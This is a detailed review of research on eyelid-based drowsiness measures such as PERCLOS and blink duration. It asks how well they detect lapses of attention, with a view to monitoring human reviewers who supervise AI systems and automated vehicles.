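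One likely reason is that head turns, glasses and reflections can block the camera's view of a driver's eyes. Reviewers sit in steadier light, but they also move their heads and eyes, especially when looking between several screens. The good results from simple tests may therefore not carry over fully to review work.

The results also depend on which outcome is measured. Most simulator studies found that PERCLOS rose as drivers weaved more in their lane, but they disagreed about crashes and braking. *Prolonged eyelid closure episodes during sleep deprivation in professional drivers* (Alvaro, Jackson and colleagues, 2016) studied 20 drivers who stayed awake for 24 hours. According to Abe, PERCLOS correlated with both their crashes and their braking time. *Slow eyelid closure as a measure of driver drowsiness* (Jackson, Raj and colleagues, 2016) tested 12 professional drivers after a similar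 night without sleep. PERCLOS correlated with weaving at 0.61, but Abe lists the study among those that found no link with crashes or braking.

Comparisons between PERCLOS and blink duration are just as mixed. The table summarises the comparisons in Abe's review, which groups PERCLOS with %TEC, a similar measure from infrared eyewear.

| What the measure had to detect | Which did better |
|---|---|
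| Lapses on the usual, visual PVT | PERCLOS or %TEC |
| Lapses on a PVT with sounds | Blink duration |
| Missed flashes of a light that came on every three seconds | PERCLOS in one study, blink duration in another |
| High self-rated sleepiness while looking straight ahead | %TEC |
| High self-rated sleepiness in a driving simulator | Blink duration |
| Crashes in a driving simulator | Blink duration, in two studies |
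| Crossing a lane line in a simulator | PERCLOS |
| Falling asleep, in patients with sleep disorders | PERCLOS |

These studies used different devices and definitions, so the table does not show that either measure suits a particular kind of task. It also gives employers no good reason to rely on blink duration alone or to rule it out.

Eyelid measures may also be useful before work begins. Abe describes a study that tested night-shift workers before they drove and then followed their ordinary driving for two weeks. Blink duration and PERCLOS in the test were the best predictors of eye closures longer than half a second while driving. An employer could run a similar test before a review shift, although evidence that eyelid measures predict later eye closures is weaker support for doing so than evidence that they predict mistakes.

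### Sensitivity, specificity and area under the curve

A monitoring system raises an alarm when its score exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity is the percentage of bad minutes, such as those with many lapses, in which the system raises an alarm. Specificity is the percentage of good minutes in which it raises none. Lowering the threshold usually improves sensitivity and worsens specificity.

The area under the curve (AUC) describes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad minute has a higher score than a randomly chosen good minute. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

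Wilkinson, Jackson and colleagues (2013), in *The accuracy of eyelid movement parameters for drowsiness detection*, tested 33 people when rested and after a short night (four hours of sleep, according to Abe). They had to respond to a light that came on every three seconds. The average duration of eye closures and the amplitude-velocity ratio, which rises as eyelids slow down, detected minutes with frequent missed signals with AUCs of 0.73 to 0.83.

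The researchers then chose alarm thresholds that best identified minutes with four missed signals, and tried the same thresholds on the PVT.

| Measure | Three or more lapses in a minute | Five or more lapses in a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Average duration of eye closures | Sensitivity 71%, specificity 88% | Sensitivity 100%, specificity 86% |
| Johns Drowsiness Scale | Sensitivity 77%, specificity 85% | Sensitivity 100%, specificity 83% |

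The perfect sensitivity in the last column is less impressive than it looks, because the PVT presents about ten signals a minute, so a person with five lapses is responding late, or not at all, to around half of them. The closure measure missed 29 percent of minutes with three or more lapses and raised a false alarm in 12 percent of the others. These figures do not show how well the measures would detect a single lapse, during which a reviewer can approve a harmful action.

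### Blink duration and the time of day

Sleepiness depends on how long a person has been awake and on the body clock, which makes people sleepiest at night. Ftouni, Rahman and colleagues (2013), in *Temporal dynamics of ocular indicators of sleepiness across sleep restriction*, kept ten young men awake for 40 hours in constant surroundings. Every hour the men rated their sleepiness and took a PVT that used sounds. The percentage of time with the eyes closed, the amplitude-velocity ratios and the Johns Drowsiness Scale varied with both the time of day and the time awake, while blink duration varied only with the time of day.

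If that result holds generally, blink duration could mislead an employer in two ways. Suppose a reviewer gets up at seven on Monday morning and works through the night until three on Tuesday afternoon. After 32 hours awake, their blinks might be little longer than they were at three on Monday afternoon. A colleague who slept all day before a night shift might have longer blinks at four in the morning just because of the hour. Comparing each person with their own rested recordings from the same time of day would help with the second problem but not the first, which would require another measure, such as PERCLOS or the speed at which the eyes reopen.

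However, ten men are too few to establish that time awake has no effect on blink duration. *Assessment of drowsiness based on ocular parameters*, a similar experiment in which 29 adults stayed awake for 30 hours, found that every eye measure rose both with time awake and at night.

*On-road driving impairment following sleep deprivation differs according to age* (Cai, Manousakis and colleagues, 2021) also found that younger drivers' blinks on a test track lengthened from 163 to 241 ms after 29 hours awake. Someone who gets up at seven has been awake for 29 hours by noon the next day, when the body clock should favour alertness. Blink duration probably does respond to long wakefulness, but less dependably than other eyelid measures.

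Abe nevertheless lists the experiment by Ftouni and colleagues among those in which blink duration detected lapses better than %TEC. The two findings are compatible, because a measure that rose only at night could still detect lapses if most of them happened at night.

### Sleep loss that the eyelids do not reveal

Moderate sleep loss is harder to detect than a night without sleep. Abe cites a simulator study of 41 people that found no change in PERCLOS after losing two or four hours of sleep. The study compared separate groups, so ordinary differences between people could have hidden a small effect. However, another simulator study, with 13 people, found a higher PERCLOS after four hours of sleep than after eight. A reviewer who sleeps five hours instead of seven may therefore show no change in PERCLOS.

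Night work does not always raise PERCLOS either. Abe and Cai and colleagues both describe a study in which 16 shift workers drove on a test track after a night shift and again after a night's sleep. Near-crashes occurred in 37.5 percent of the drives after the night shift and in none of the others. The Johns Drowsiness Scale rose after the night shift, but the percentage of time with eyes closed (%TEC) did not change, so an employer who recorded only %TEC would have missed the danger.

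Age makes a large difference. Cai and colleagues compared 16 drivers aged 21 to 33 with 17 aged 50 to 65. Each person drove for up to two hours when rested and again after 29 hours awake, with an instructor ready to brake.

| Average | Younger, rested | Younger, 29 hours awake | Older, rested | Older, 29 hours awake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane departures per 15 minutes | 0.22 | 2.47 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
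| PERCLOS (%) | 3.2 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Blink duration (ms) | 163 | 241 | 195 | 213 |
| KSS rating | 3.4 | 7.1 | 3.6 | 6.6 |

After the sleepless night, the older drivers left their lane about three and a half times as often, but neither their PERCLOS nor their blink duration rose significantly. They did rate themselves much sleepier when asked a single question, so for these drivers self-rating was a better sign of sleepiness than the camera measures.

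Cai and colleagues suggest that sleep loss may have made the older drivers inattentive without making them fall asleep. A later laboratory study, *Age-related vulnerability to sleep deprivation is task dependent*, supports this. Younger and older adults who had stayed awake past their usual bedtime both averaged about 13 lapses lasting between half a second and three seconds on the PVT, but the younger group averaged 4.4 microsleeps, as measured from brain waves, and the older group 1.1. An eyelid monitor would probably miss many of the older group's lapses, because that group had fewer microsleeps to detect.

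Even the younger drivers' PERCLOS rose only from 3.2 to 5.5 percent, or about 1.4 extra seconds of eye closure per minute. Counting ordinary blinks can change PERCLOS by more than that, so software that handles blinks inconsistently could hide the effect of a sleepless night or produce a false effect.

A single limit for everyone would also work badly. The rested older drivers' blink durations averaged 195 ms, with a standard deviation of 90 ms. A limit of 240 ms, close to the sleep-deprived younger drivers' average, would probably flag many older people who had slept well.

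### Two devices on the same people

Jackson, Kennedy and colleagues (2016), in *The utility of automated measures of ocular metrics for detecting driver drowsiness*, recorded 22 young adults with two devices, the Copilot camera and Optalert infrared eyewear. The participants drove a simulator for 30 minutes and took the PVT, once when rested and once after a sleepless night.

With Optalert, the percentage of time with eyes closed and the Johns Drowsiness Scale score both rose after the sleepless night. These scores correlated at 0.46 to 0.69 with crashes, lapses and self-rated sleepiness. With the Copilot camera, PERCLOS did not change in either task, so an employer using only that device would have missed the effect of the sleepless night.

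Abe suggests that Copilot may have failed because it took only three readings per second and worked over a limited range of gaze directions. That may be part of the explanation, but the same device registered a rise in PERCLOS in the 12 professional drivers whom Jackson, Raj and colleagues tested. Its measured accuracy may depend on who is tested, how they sit, or chance in small samples. A successful test of one device is therefore weak evidence that another device will work, or even that the same device will work in a different setting.

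Jackson and colleagues also gave participants alcohol in a separate session and used the average number of lapses at a blood alcohol level of 0.05 percent as the standard for "frequent lapses." After the sleepless night, eyelid closure duration identified people with that many lapses with an AUC of 0.87. This is a good result for detecting serious impairment, at least in people with an average age of 21.

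### Stable differences between people

Some people are far more vulnerable to sleep loss than others. In the 42-hour experiment, six of the 14 men had 69 percent of the lapses. Four of the men repeated the experiment four to seven months later, and each showed a pattern of lapses much like his first.

Eyelid responses are similarly stable. Abe describes a study in which 12 adults stayed awake for 26 hours on two occasions. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people, was higher for PERCLOS than for brain waves, heart rate, self-ratings or the PVT. A person whose eyelids drooped heavily the first time was likely to show the same response the second time.

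This stability makes a change in one person's PERCLOS easier to interpret. But a recording from a rested morning shows only what a reviewer's eyes look like when alert. To learn how much their eyelids droop when they are sleepy, an employer would also need recordings made after they had lost sleep, such as at the end of a night shift. Without these, the employer cannot tell a reviewer who resists sleep loss from one whose performance suffers even though their eyes stay open.

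### Tests on new people

A system may appear accurate because its developers tested it on the same people they used to build it. The 1998 PERCLOS result avoids this problem because Wierwille and colleagues had fixed the definition four years earlier, using different people. After the experiment, Dinges and colleagues sent the lapse data to the companies to help them improve their algorithms, and warned that any improved version would need a new test. Wilkinson and colleagues tried their thresholds on a new task, but apparently with the same participants.

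Abe's review describes an algorithm trained on 65 drivers and tested on seven others. Using steering, pedal movements and speed, it identified drowsy lane departures better than PERCLOS did. Seven people are too few to show how well it would work across a workforce. Supervising an AI system also produces no driving data, so a similar system would have to use signs such as typing or scrolling.

The National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence's *Assessment of Drowsiness Using the Johns Drowsiness Scale (JDS)* (2026) analysed 25 drivers who had slept normally and then drove a dull route on real roads with cruise control. About 80 percent of them reached a score of 7 on the scale before they first left their lane, on average nearly 12 minutes earlier. Results for PERCLOS were similar. This suggests that eyelid measures can give useful warning even in people who have not lost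 sleep.

The Johns Drowsiness Scale's formula dates from 2007 and was not developed on these drivers. But the researchers tried several thresholds on the same drivers, so the threshold of 7 still needs a separate test. The 80 percent figure also doesn't show how often drivers reached 7 but stayed safely in their lane.

*Drowsiness Metrics and Thresholds* draws on all 61 drivers from the same study. Eyelid closures longer than two seconds occurred mainly when sleepiness ratings were high. The drivers' own ratings correctly identified 64 to 74 percent of drowsy periods, depending on the standard used for comparison, and wrongly flagged 22 to 32 percent of the other periods as drowsy. PERCLOS detected a larger share of drowsy periods overall, and combinations of measures were more accurate than single ones.

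One of those standards was the judgement of trained observers. Observers usually look at the face, including the eyelids, so they will tend to agree with an eyelid measure even when both are wrong about the driver's alertness.

Some recent studies cannot validate eyelid measures because they assume that the measures are correct. *Improved drowsiness detection in drivers through optimum pairing of EEG features* uses eye closure to label periods as drowsy and then tests brain waves against those labels. *Remote Tower Air Traffic Controller Multimodal Fatigue Detection* reports a correlation of 0.94 between PERCLOS and self-rated fatigue, but only after the researchers had removed the borderline ratings, which are the hardest to classify. The researchers also used PERCLOS to check the ratings, rather than the reverse.

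Videos of acted drowsiness are also a weak basis for testing. *Emotion-Aware Contextual Modelling for Robust Driver Fatigue Detection* warns that people in some public video collections pretend to be drowsy, with exaggerated yawns and gestures. A system that performs well on these videos may fail with a sleepy reviewer who shows few obvious signs.

*Safety Use Case Analysis and Likely Benefits of DMS*, by Fitzharris, Lenné and colleagues, describes the broader testing that Euro NCAP, Europe's car-safety rating programme, has required since January 2026. Lenné works for Seeing Machines, which makes driver-monitoring systems. Carmakers must report the percentage of cases that a system detects and the number of false alerts per hour. The test drivers must vary in age, sex, complexion and how widely their eyes open, and the conditions must include different lighting and eyewear. The programme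 counts a driver as drowsy at a KSS rating above 7, so a system can pass this part of the test by matching drivers' reports of their own sleepiness, even if it cannot detect when they would miss a hazard.

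## Do people get sleepy while supervising automation, and do their eyelids show it?

In the laboratory, watching a machine often makes rested people nod off. Employers need to know this because supervisors have usually slept before a shift, while most tests of eyelid measures used people whom researchers had kept awake.

### Microsleeps in rested people

The 15 men in the arrow-tracking experiment by Peiris and colleagues had slept for 7.8 hours on average, and the researchers asked them to stay alert. Eight of them still had at least one microsleep by the strictest definition, which required both a stopped arrow and signs of sleep on video. Their first microsleep came after 22 minutes on average, and the earliest came after five and a half minutes. Microsleeps most often lasted two to three seconds.

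Seven of the men had no microsleeps by this count, while two had 123 and 144 over their two sessions, together more than half of the group's total.

*Attention lapses and behavioural microsleeps during tracking, psychomotor vigilance, and dual tasks* (Buckley, Helton and colleagues, 2016) summarises this experiment and a later one from the same group. It reports that 53 to 80 percent of rested adults have microsleeps during a monotonous task of up to an hour, with averages of 29 to 79 an hour. The average of 29 includes only the eight men who had any microsleeps, so it is nearly twice the average for all 15.

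*Efficient and Regular Patterns of Nighttime Sleep are Related to Increased Vulnerability* (Innes, Poudel and Jones, 2013) describes the later experiment. Fourteen of 20 rested people had at least 36 microsleeps in 50 minutes, two had one or two, and four had none. The average therefore describes hardly any of them, and a team of reviewers could include some people who nod off repeatedly and others who never do.

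The warm, dim room in the earlier experiment encouraged sleep. Peiris and colleagues expect far fewer lapses on a real road, where driving is more stimulating and mistakes have more serious consequences. Among supervisors, control-room operators watching a screen on which little happens have the job most like the laboratory task.

### Adding a second task

Buckley and colleagues tested whether a busier task prevents microsleeps. In the early afternoon, 23 rested adults each did three half-hour tasks: following a moving disc with a joystick, taking a PVT, and doing both at once.

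Participants had 51 microsleeps when they did only the joystick task, or about four per person per hour, well below the earlier rates. With the PVT added, the total fell to five. Two people accounted for 32 of the 51 and had none in the combined task, and 11 people had no microsleeps in either condition. The size of the drop therefore depends heavily on a few sleepy participants.

However, the median number of lapses on the PVT rose from three in the PVT alone to 15 in the combined task, and 21 of the 23 participants had more. Some of this increase may come from attending to two things at once. The researchers allowed for this by subtracting 34 ms from each reaction time in the combined task, based on the difference between people's fastest responses in the two conditions. Someone busy catching up with the disc could still be delayed by much more than 34 ms. But lapses also increased faster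 over the half-hour in the combined task, which suggests that the extra effort wore people out.

These results suggest that if a drowsy control-room operator were given a second screen to watch, their eyes would close less often and their eyelid score would improve. But they might respond late to more signals while their eyes were open.

### Drivers of automated cars

Driving a partly automated car is a form of live monitoring, because the car steers and keeps its distance from other traffic while the driver watches the road, ready to take over.

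*Effects of partially automated driving on the development of driver sleepiness* (Ahlström, Zemblys and colleagues, 2021) compared manual with partly automated driving in 89 drivers on a Swedish motorway, by day after a full night's sleep and at night after sleep loss. Self-rated sleepiness, blink duration and PERCLOS were markedly higher at night. Automation made blinks longer and drivers slightly sleepier at night, but had little or no effect by day. Because drivers had also lost sleep before the night drives, the study can't separate the effect of the hour from that of sleep loss.

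Automation had a clearer effect on eye closure in a simulator. In *Effects of Automation and Fatigue on Drivers from Various Age Groups* (2022), Arefnezhad, Eichberger and Koglbauer tested 89 people aged 20 to 85, once when rested and once after either 16 hours awake or a night with four hours of sleep. Each time, they drove for 30 minutes manually and 30 minutes with automation. PERCLOS averaged about 3.5 percent in manual driving and 6 percent with automation, or roughly a second and a half more eye closure per minute. The gap was wider when the drivers were tired, and the gap in peak PERCLOS was wider in people under 50 than in older drivers.

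The drivers also reacted more slowly with automation. Three times per drive, a coffee-cup icon appeared on the display, and they had to press the steering wheel to remove it. Some of the delay could be the time needed to reach the wheel, since people who are not steering may take their hands off it. Tiredness widened the PERCLOS gap but did not significantly slow these reactions. With only three icons per drive, the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

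*Mind the road* reports a similar result for rested drivers in a simulator. Their PERCLOS increased during the drive and was higher with automation, although they did not rate themselves as significantly sleepier. The paper suggests that the drivers may have been drowsier than they realised. Or they may have looked down more often when they did not have to steer, which lowers the upper eyelid and can make the eyes appear more closed to a camera.

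Rested drivers showed more eye closure under automation in a simulator, but little or no increase on a real motorway. Abe suggests that real danger may keep drivers alert. Reviewers fall between the simulator drivers and the motorway drivers, because they sit safely in a quiet room but their mistakes can do real harm. It is unclear whether the risk of causing harm is enough to keep a rested reviewer awake.

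*Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* (Flynn-Evans, Wong and colleagues, 2021) used electrodes near the eyes to detect another sign of sleepiness, the slow side-to-side rolling of the eyes that begins as people fall asleep. Across three experiments, 59 people spent about 48 minutes driving a simulator and another 48 supervising it while it drove itself. After each drive, they rated their sleepiness and took a five-minute PVT. In the third experiment, participants listened to music of their choice during the drives.

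| Average, driving → supervising | Slow rolling eye movements | KSS rating | PVT lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 5.0 → 14.5 | 5.4 → 6.9 | 1.0 → 2.3 |
| Repeat | 0.8 → 6.9 | 5.5 → 6.6 | 0.6 → 1.7 |
| With music | 0.8 → 5.8 | 4.7 → 5.9 | 0.8 → 0.5 |

Supervising made people sleepier in all three experiments. The lapse figures for the first experiment come from only nine people, but the repeat found a similar increase. With music, slow eye movements increased significantly but lapses did not. These results are good evidence that supervising makes people sleepier than driving does, but they do not show whether an eyelid camera would have detected the difference.

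Some automated cars let the driver stop watching the road until the system asks them to take over. *Misuse or abuse of automation?* (Wörle and Metz) describes a simulator study of such a system in which half of the participants slept. Wörle, Metz and Baumann (2021), in *Sleep inertia in automated driving*, used brain waves to confirm that drivers had fallen asleep, and found that they took over control less well afterwards. Abe lists an experiment by Wörle and colleagues with 61 drivers in which PERCLOS was higher after sleep than in alert driving. A supervisor just woken by an alarm may therefore still be impaired, and their eyelids may show it.

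Side tasks can keep drivers of automated cars awake. Arefnezhad and colleagues cite an experiment in which drowsiness, judged from eyelid movements, increased during automated driving but stayed roughly constant when drivers also took a quiz. *Age-related differences in effects of non-driving related tasks on takeover performance* used blink duration to track drowsiness and found that side tasks countered it in younger drivers but delayed reactions in older drivers.

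### Controllers, drone operators and pilots

Air traffic controllers and drone operators do work that looks more like supervising an AI system at a screen. Abe describes a study by Zhang and colleagues that measured PERCLOS in 67 air traffic controllers with a front-facing laptop camera. The controllers did a simple reaction task at different times of day. PERCLOS was higher between 6 p.m. and 8 a.m. than during the day among the 32 controllers at a terminal control unit, but did not change among the 35 at another unit.

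The two groups worked different numbers of night shifts, which may have affected how their body clocks adjusted. The result shows that an ordinary laptop camera can detect a change late in the day in some workers. The second group may have been sleepy without their eyelids showing it. The camera also did not record them while they were controlling traffic.

McKinley, McIntire and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluation of Eye Metrics as a Detector of Fatigue*, tested people on tasks closer to their actual work. According to Abe, the researchers kept ten people awake for up to 28 hours and had them operate a simulated drone and search for targets. Performance declined, but PERCLOS did not change.

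The tired operators' eyes may have stayed open at the screen, or the device may have failed to measure the closures. The experiment cannot show which, because the same device also recorded no change in PERCLOS during the PVT, a test in which most other experiments on sleep-deprived people find an increase. McKinley and colleagues blamed the high variability of their PERCLOS readings. With only ten participants, the experiment could also have missed a real but modest change. It therefore doesn't settle whether an employer can rely on PERCLOS to detect sleepiness in operators at a screen.

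In the target task, however, the irregularity of the pupil's movements was more closely related to reaction time than PERCLOS was. When people must search a screen, their eye movements may be more informative than their eyelid closure.

Pilots spend much of a long flight supervising automated systems. In the European Cockpit Association's 2026 survey, 76 percent of 7,200 pilots reported a microsleep on duty in the past month. The survey is better evidence that microsleeps happen in real supervisory work than of how common they are. The association represents pilots and commissioned the survey, and tired pilots may have been more willing to answer it. The figure also relies on pilots' own reports. In the experiment by Peiris and colleagues, almost all the men who had lapsed realised it afterwards, but four also reported lapses in sessions where the researchers had found none. Even if every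 pilot answered accurately, one microsleep in a month of flying is a far lower rate than dozens in an hour.

Some evidence links pilots' eyelid movements to their flying errors. *Combined eye activity measures accurately estimate changes in sustained visual task performance* (Van Orden, Jung and Makeig, 2000) cites an experiment in which ten sleep-deprived people flew for four and a half hours. During straight and level flight, the number of eyelid closures longer than 200 ms and the distance the eyelids moved in a blink together accounted for 65 percent of the variation in errors. This close fit came from only ten people and may not hold for others.

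### Eyelids during a long watch

Blinking also changes as a task goes on, even when people have not lost sleep. In *Blinks, Saccades, and Fixation Pauses During Vigilance Task Performance*, a report for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, Stern, Boyer and colleagues (1994) recorded people during three two-hour sessions of a simulated air traffic control task. As a session went on, participants blinked more often, their eyes took longer to close, and they had more bursts of blinks. The researchers attributed these changes to brief lapses of attention or microsleeps rather than to a steady decline in alertness. If they were right, averaging a reviewer's blinks over an hour could hide these lapses.

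Similar changes appeared sooner in experiments on tasks meant to resemble military screen work. In one, 20 people wore an eye tracker during four 40-minute sessions of a simulation of a cyber operator's task. Blink frequency, blink duration, PERCLOS and signal detection all changed significantly during the sessions. In another, 19 people did a vigilance task on four separate days. Their blinks became longer and more frequent as their performance declined and blood flow slowed on the right side of the brain.

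These trends do not show that a person's longest blinks come when they miss something. Eyes also dry out and people slump in their chairs during a long session, so blinks could lengthen over the same 40 minutes as performance declines without either explaining the other. To test the link, researchers need to compare blink duration and performance minute by minute.

Van Orden and colleagues compared people's eye measurements with their performance on a tracking task. Participants used a trackball to keep a drifting disc inside a ring for 53 minutes, on two different days. Over one-minute windows, people spent more time with their eyes closed when they were tracking badly. A model that combined blinks, gaze and pupil size estimated each person's tracking error on another day, and its estimates had an average correlation of 0.67 with the actual error.

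However, the researchers analysed only nine of their 29 participants, chosen because their tracking was poor at times in both sessions. Most of the others performed fairly well throughout. The method may therefore work for a reviewer already known to struggle, but the experiment does not show how often it would raise false alarms about one who does not. Blink measurements may not have been essential. A model that used only how often and how long people fixed their gaze reached a correlation of 0.68, although the researchers fitted it to the same sessions. Such a model also captures some eye closure indirectly, because closing the eyes reduces the time spent looking at anything.

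Abe's review found that PERCLOS generally increases with time on task, in both the PVT and driving. The increase during the PVT was steepest in people who had been awake for 20 to 34 hours, and on real roads it was steepest at night. In a visual search task, PERCLOS also increased more when people had to make extra effort to find a target that could appear in any of five places. Reviewers who search long outputs for a fault might show the same change, so a higher PERCLOS at the end of a shift does not prove that they slept badly.

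### Sleepiness from the night before and sleepiness from the task

If a reviewer's eyelids droop, an employer would want to know whether the reviewer arrived short of sleep or the work made them sleepy. In *Asleep at the automated wheel*, Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues (2019) treated these as separate kinds of fatigue in a simulator study of 60 drivers. About 30 minutes of automated driving with nothing else to do could leave up to half of drivers drowsy or falling asleep. For drivers who were already short of sleep, 15 minutes was enough.

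Innes and colleagues measured both effects in the same 16 people. Participants lay in a brain scanner and used a joystick to follow a moving disc for 20 minutes in the early afternoon. They averaged 11.4 microsleeps even after a normal night, and 27.9 after only four hours in bed. Lying down probably raised both numbers, so neither predicts how many microsleeps someone at a desk would have.

Participants took a ten-minute PVT just before the tracking task, but neither their reaction times nor their lapses correlated with the number of microsleeps that followed. After the short night, they averaged 1.3 lapses on the PVT and about 28 microsleeps in the duller task. An employer who gives reviewers a PVT at the start of a shift might therefore pass someone who nods off within the hour.

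People who normally slept more efficiently, spending less of their time in bed awake, tended to have more microsleeps after the short night (a correlation of 0.73). Innes and colleagues suggest that some people may keep regular hours because they suffer when their routine is disrupted. The finding is tentative because the study had only 16 participants, but it is a reason not to assume that a reviewer with a regular sleep pattern will cope well with an occasional night shift.

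An employer could help separate the two causes by comparing eyelid recordings from the start of a shift with those from later hours. Drooping eyelids in the first few minutes would point to lost sleep or the time of day. If the eyelids began to droop only after an hour and recovered when the reviewer switched to different work, the task would be the more likely cause.

But a dull task can also reveal sleepiness that people already had. Flynn-Evans and colleagues' participants slept only about six hours a night at home. In the repeat experiment, those who slept least had the most slow eye movements while supervising, but not while driving. A reviewer who is short of sleep could seem alert during a lively handover meeting, then begin to nod off when little is arriving in the queue.

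## What kinds of inattention happen with the eyes open?

Supervisors can miss things with their eyes open because they are sleepy, thinking about something else, or looking straight at a problem without recognising it. An eyelid monitor may record nothing unusual in any of these cases, whereas it can record closed eyes when a reviewer nods off at a quiet queue.

### What people do during a lapse

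A lapse on the PVT shows only that someone responded late or not at all. In *PVT lapses differ according to eyes open, closed, or looking away*, Anderson, Wales and Horne (2010) filmed 24 healthy young adults from the front and from above to find out what they were doing when they lapsed. The participants took a 30-minute PVT at 10 p.m. and again at 4 a.m. during a night without sleep. For every response that took half a second or longer, the researchers checked the video to see whether the person's eyes were open, their eyes were closed or their head was turned.

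Eyes-open lapses were the most common. All three kinds became more frequent as people grew sleepier, so a lapse with open eyes at four in the morning may still be due to lack of sleep.

The slower the response, the more likely the person's eyes were closed. Lapses of 500 to 549 ms were 95 percent likely to be with the eyes open. At 1,217 ms the odds were even, and lapses longer than 2,669 ms were 95 percent likely to be with the eyes closed. *Age-related vulnerability to sleep deprivation is task dependent* therefore uses the speed of responses under 500 ms as a sign of how well people perform with their eyes open.

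According to these figures, a camera system that counts only closures of more than a second can find most of the longest lapses but misses most of the short ones. If someone's eyes close just as the PVT counter appears and reopen a second later, the person still needs about 0.3 seconds to see the counter and press the button, so the response takes about 1.3 seconds. Roughly half of lapses of that length happen with the eyes open, as do almost all lapses near half a second, and the camera then has no closure to time. The system does catch a few short lapses, because a closure that began before the counter appeared may delay the response by less than a second. Lowering the limit to half a second would not help with lapses in which the eyes never close.

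Answering half a second late does no harm in review work, but missing a fault does. A reaction test cannot show whether the same lapse in attention, in the middle of a line of code, would make the reviewer miss one.

Anderson and colleagues also tested distraction. In half of the sessions, a television at a right angle to the participant showed a popular programme. Participants had more head-turn lapses with the television on, and the effect was stronger when they were sleepy. A tired reviewer may therefore look at a phone or a colleague more often instead of closing their eyes. A desk camera would record missing data while the eyes were out of view, and software that skips those seconds would discard a possible sign of sleepiness.

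### Faint and brief signals

How often people lapse with their eyes open also depends on the task. Snipes, Meier and colleagues (2024), in *Extended wakefulness alters the relationship between EEG oscillations and performance*, tested 18 young adults when rested and again after a night of only four hours' sleep followed by about 20 hours awake. The participants took the ordinary ten-minute PVT and a 12-minute task with fainter signals, in which they kept their eyes on a red rectangle while grey circles appeared at random places in one half of the screen. Each circle shrank to nothing within half a second. The researchers counted a lapse when a person did not respond within one second.

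| Share of all signals | PVT | Faint circles |
|---|---|---|
| Lapses when rested | 3% | 12% |
| Lapses after about 20 hours awake | 10% | 33% |
| Eyes-open lapses after about 20 hours awake | 4% | 22% |

After the long period awake, people had their eyes open in about 40 percent of PVT lapses and two-thirds of the lapses with faint circles. Even a perfect detector of closed eyes would have missed the lapses with open eyes.

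Some of those circles were hard to see. When rested and with their eyes open, participants missed 1.3 percent of the circles closest to the rectangle but 26 percent of those farthest away. But difficulty alone cannot explain the increase in eyes-open lapses after sleep loss. Even if people's eyes had been open for every lapse in the rested sessions, eyes-open lapses would have risen from 12 to 22 percent of signals. That ten-point increase is almost as large as the entire share of lapses with closed eyes, which was 11 percent. Time on task may account for part of the rise, because participants did the task three times within a few hours at the end of their long day.

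The setting probably also affected the results. Snipes and colleagues turned off the lights and seated participants in an armchair with a headrest and a footrest to make lapses more likely. They think this may be why eyes-closed lapses made up a larger share of PVT lapses in their experiment than in Anderson and colleagues'. A reviewer at a desk in a lit office might close their eyes less often, in which case a camera would miss an even larger share of lapses.

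In rested people, lapses were associated with closed eyes only around the time the circle was visible, which the researchers attribute to blinks that happened to coincide with it. After sleep loss, the eyes were also more likely to be closed about two seconds before and after a missed circle, probably because of microsleeps. An eyelid monitor could detect those longer closures, but it would register nothing unusual if a rested operator blinked normally and missed a half-second signal.

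Brain recordings suggest one way that sleepiness could cause a lapse while the eyes are open. Snipes and colleagues looked for short bursts of theta waves, slower brain waves that become more common as people get sleepy, and excluded signals recorded while a person's eyes were closed. After sleep loss, participants missed 23 percent of circles that followed the smallest bursts and 33 percent of those that followed the largest. The researchers suggest that large bursts may be episodes of "local sleep", in which part of the brain briefly behaves as if asleep while the person remains awake. The analysis was exploratory and included only 14 people, so the finding needs confirmation. If it is right, a reviewer can have a sleep-related lapse in attention with their eyes open.

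### Missed sounds

Sounds test an eyelid measure more fairly than lights do, because people can hear with their eyes closed. In *Now you hear me, now you don't*, Ong, Asplund and colleagues (2013) had 19 young adults respond to sounds after normal sleep and again after about 24 hours awake. They used video to rate how open each person's eyes were at each sound, from 1 (fully closed) to 9 (fully open). They counted a lapse when a response took more than 800 ms or never came.

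In sleep-deprived people, lapses became much more frequent the further the eyes had closed. In rested people, the association was weak.

One reason may be that rested people nearly always had their eyes open. With so little variation in eye closure, even a real link to missed sounds would be hard to detect. Rested people may also miss sounds for reasons unrelated to sleep. Either way, an eyelid measure that works well at the end of a night shift could reveal little about a rested radiologist reading reports mid-morning.

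People who missed more sounds after the sleepless night also had more variable eye closure, which an hourly average would hide.

### Mindless reading

Reviewers spend much of their time reading, and people can move their eyes along the lines while thinking about something else. Psychologists call this mindless reading. To study it, they usually interrupt readers at unpredictable moments and ask what they were thinking about. They then compare the eye recordings from just before readers said their minds had wandered with those from just before readers said they were thinking about the text.

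Reichle, Reineberg and Schooler, in *Eye Movements During Mindless Reading* (2010), had four students read all of Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility* in 12 to 15 one-hour sessions. Every two to four minutes, the students answered a computer prompt about whether they had been "zoning out". They said yes about 9 percent of the time, and they also pressed a key when they noticed it themselves. They still answered 81 percent of the comprehension questions correctly, so a reader can zone out repeatedly and understand most of a text. Understanding most of a code change may not be enough, because a single line can be dangerous.

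Before the students reported zoning out, their fixations (the moments when the eyes rest on one spot) tended to be longer. Readers normally spend less time on short and common words, but this pattern weakened before the reports. Some of these differences appeared even when the researchers looked at the full two minutes before a report, though the researchers could not tell whether the students' minds had wandered continuously or had drifted in and out.

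Smilek, Carriere and Cheyne studied blinking in the same year. Twelve people read passages from a popular science book and answered 20 questions about where their attention was. They blinked more often in the five seconds before they reported mind wandering than in the five seconds before they reported paying attention. The researchers suggested that frequent blinking might help to block out the text. They did not measure how long each blink lasted.

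Later studies did not consistently support this result. Steindorf and Rummel (2019), in *Do your eyes give you away?*, reviewed five experiments on eye movements during mindless reading, including those by Reichle and Smilek and their colleagues. Of the three that reported blink counts, two found more blinking during mindless reading and one found no difference. Frank and colleagues, who ran one of the two positive studies, found the effect in only about half of their participants and advised against using blinks as a marker of mind wandering.

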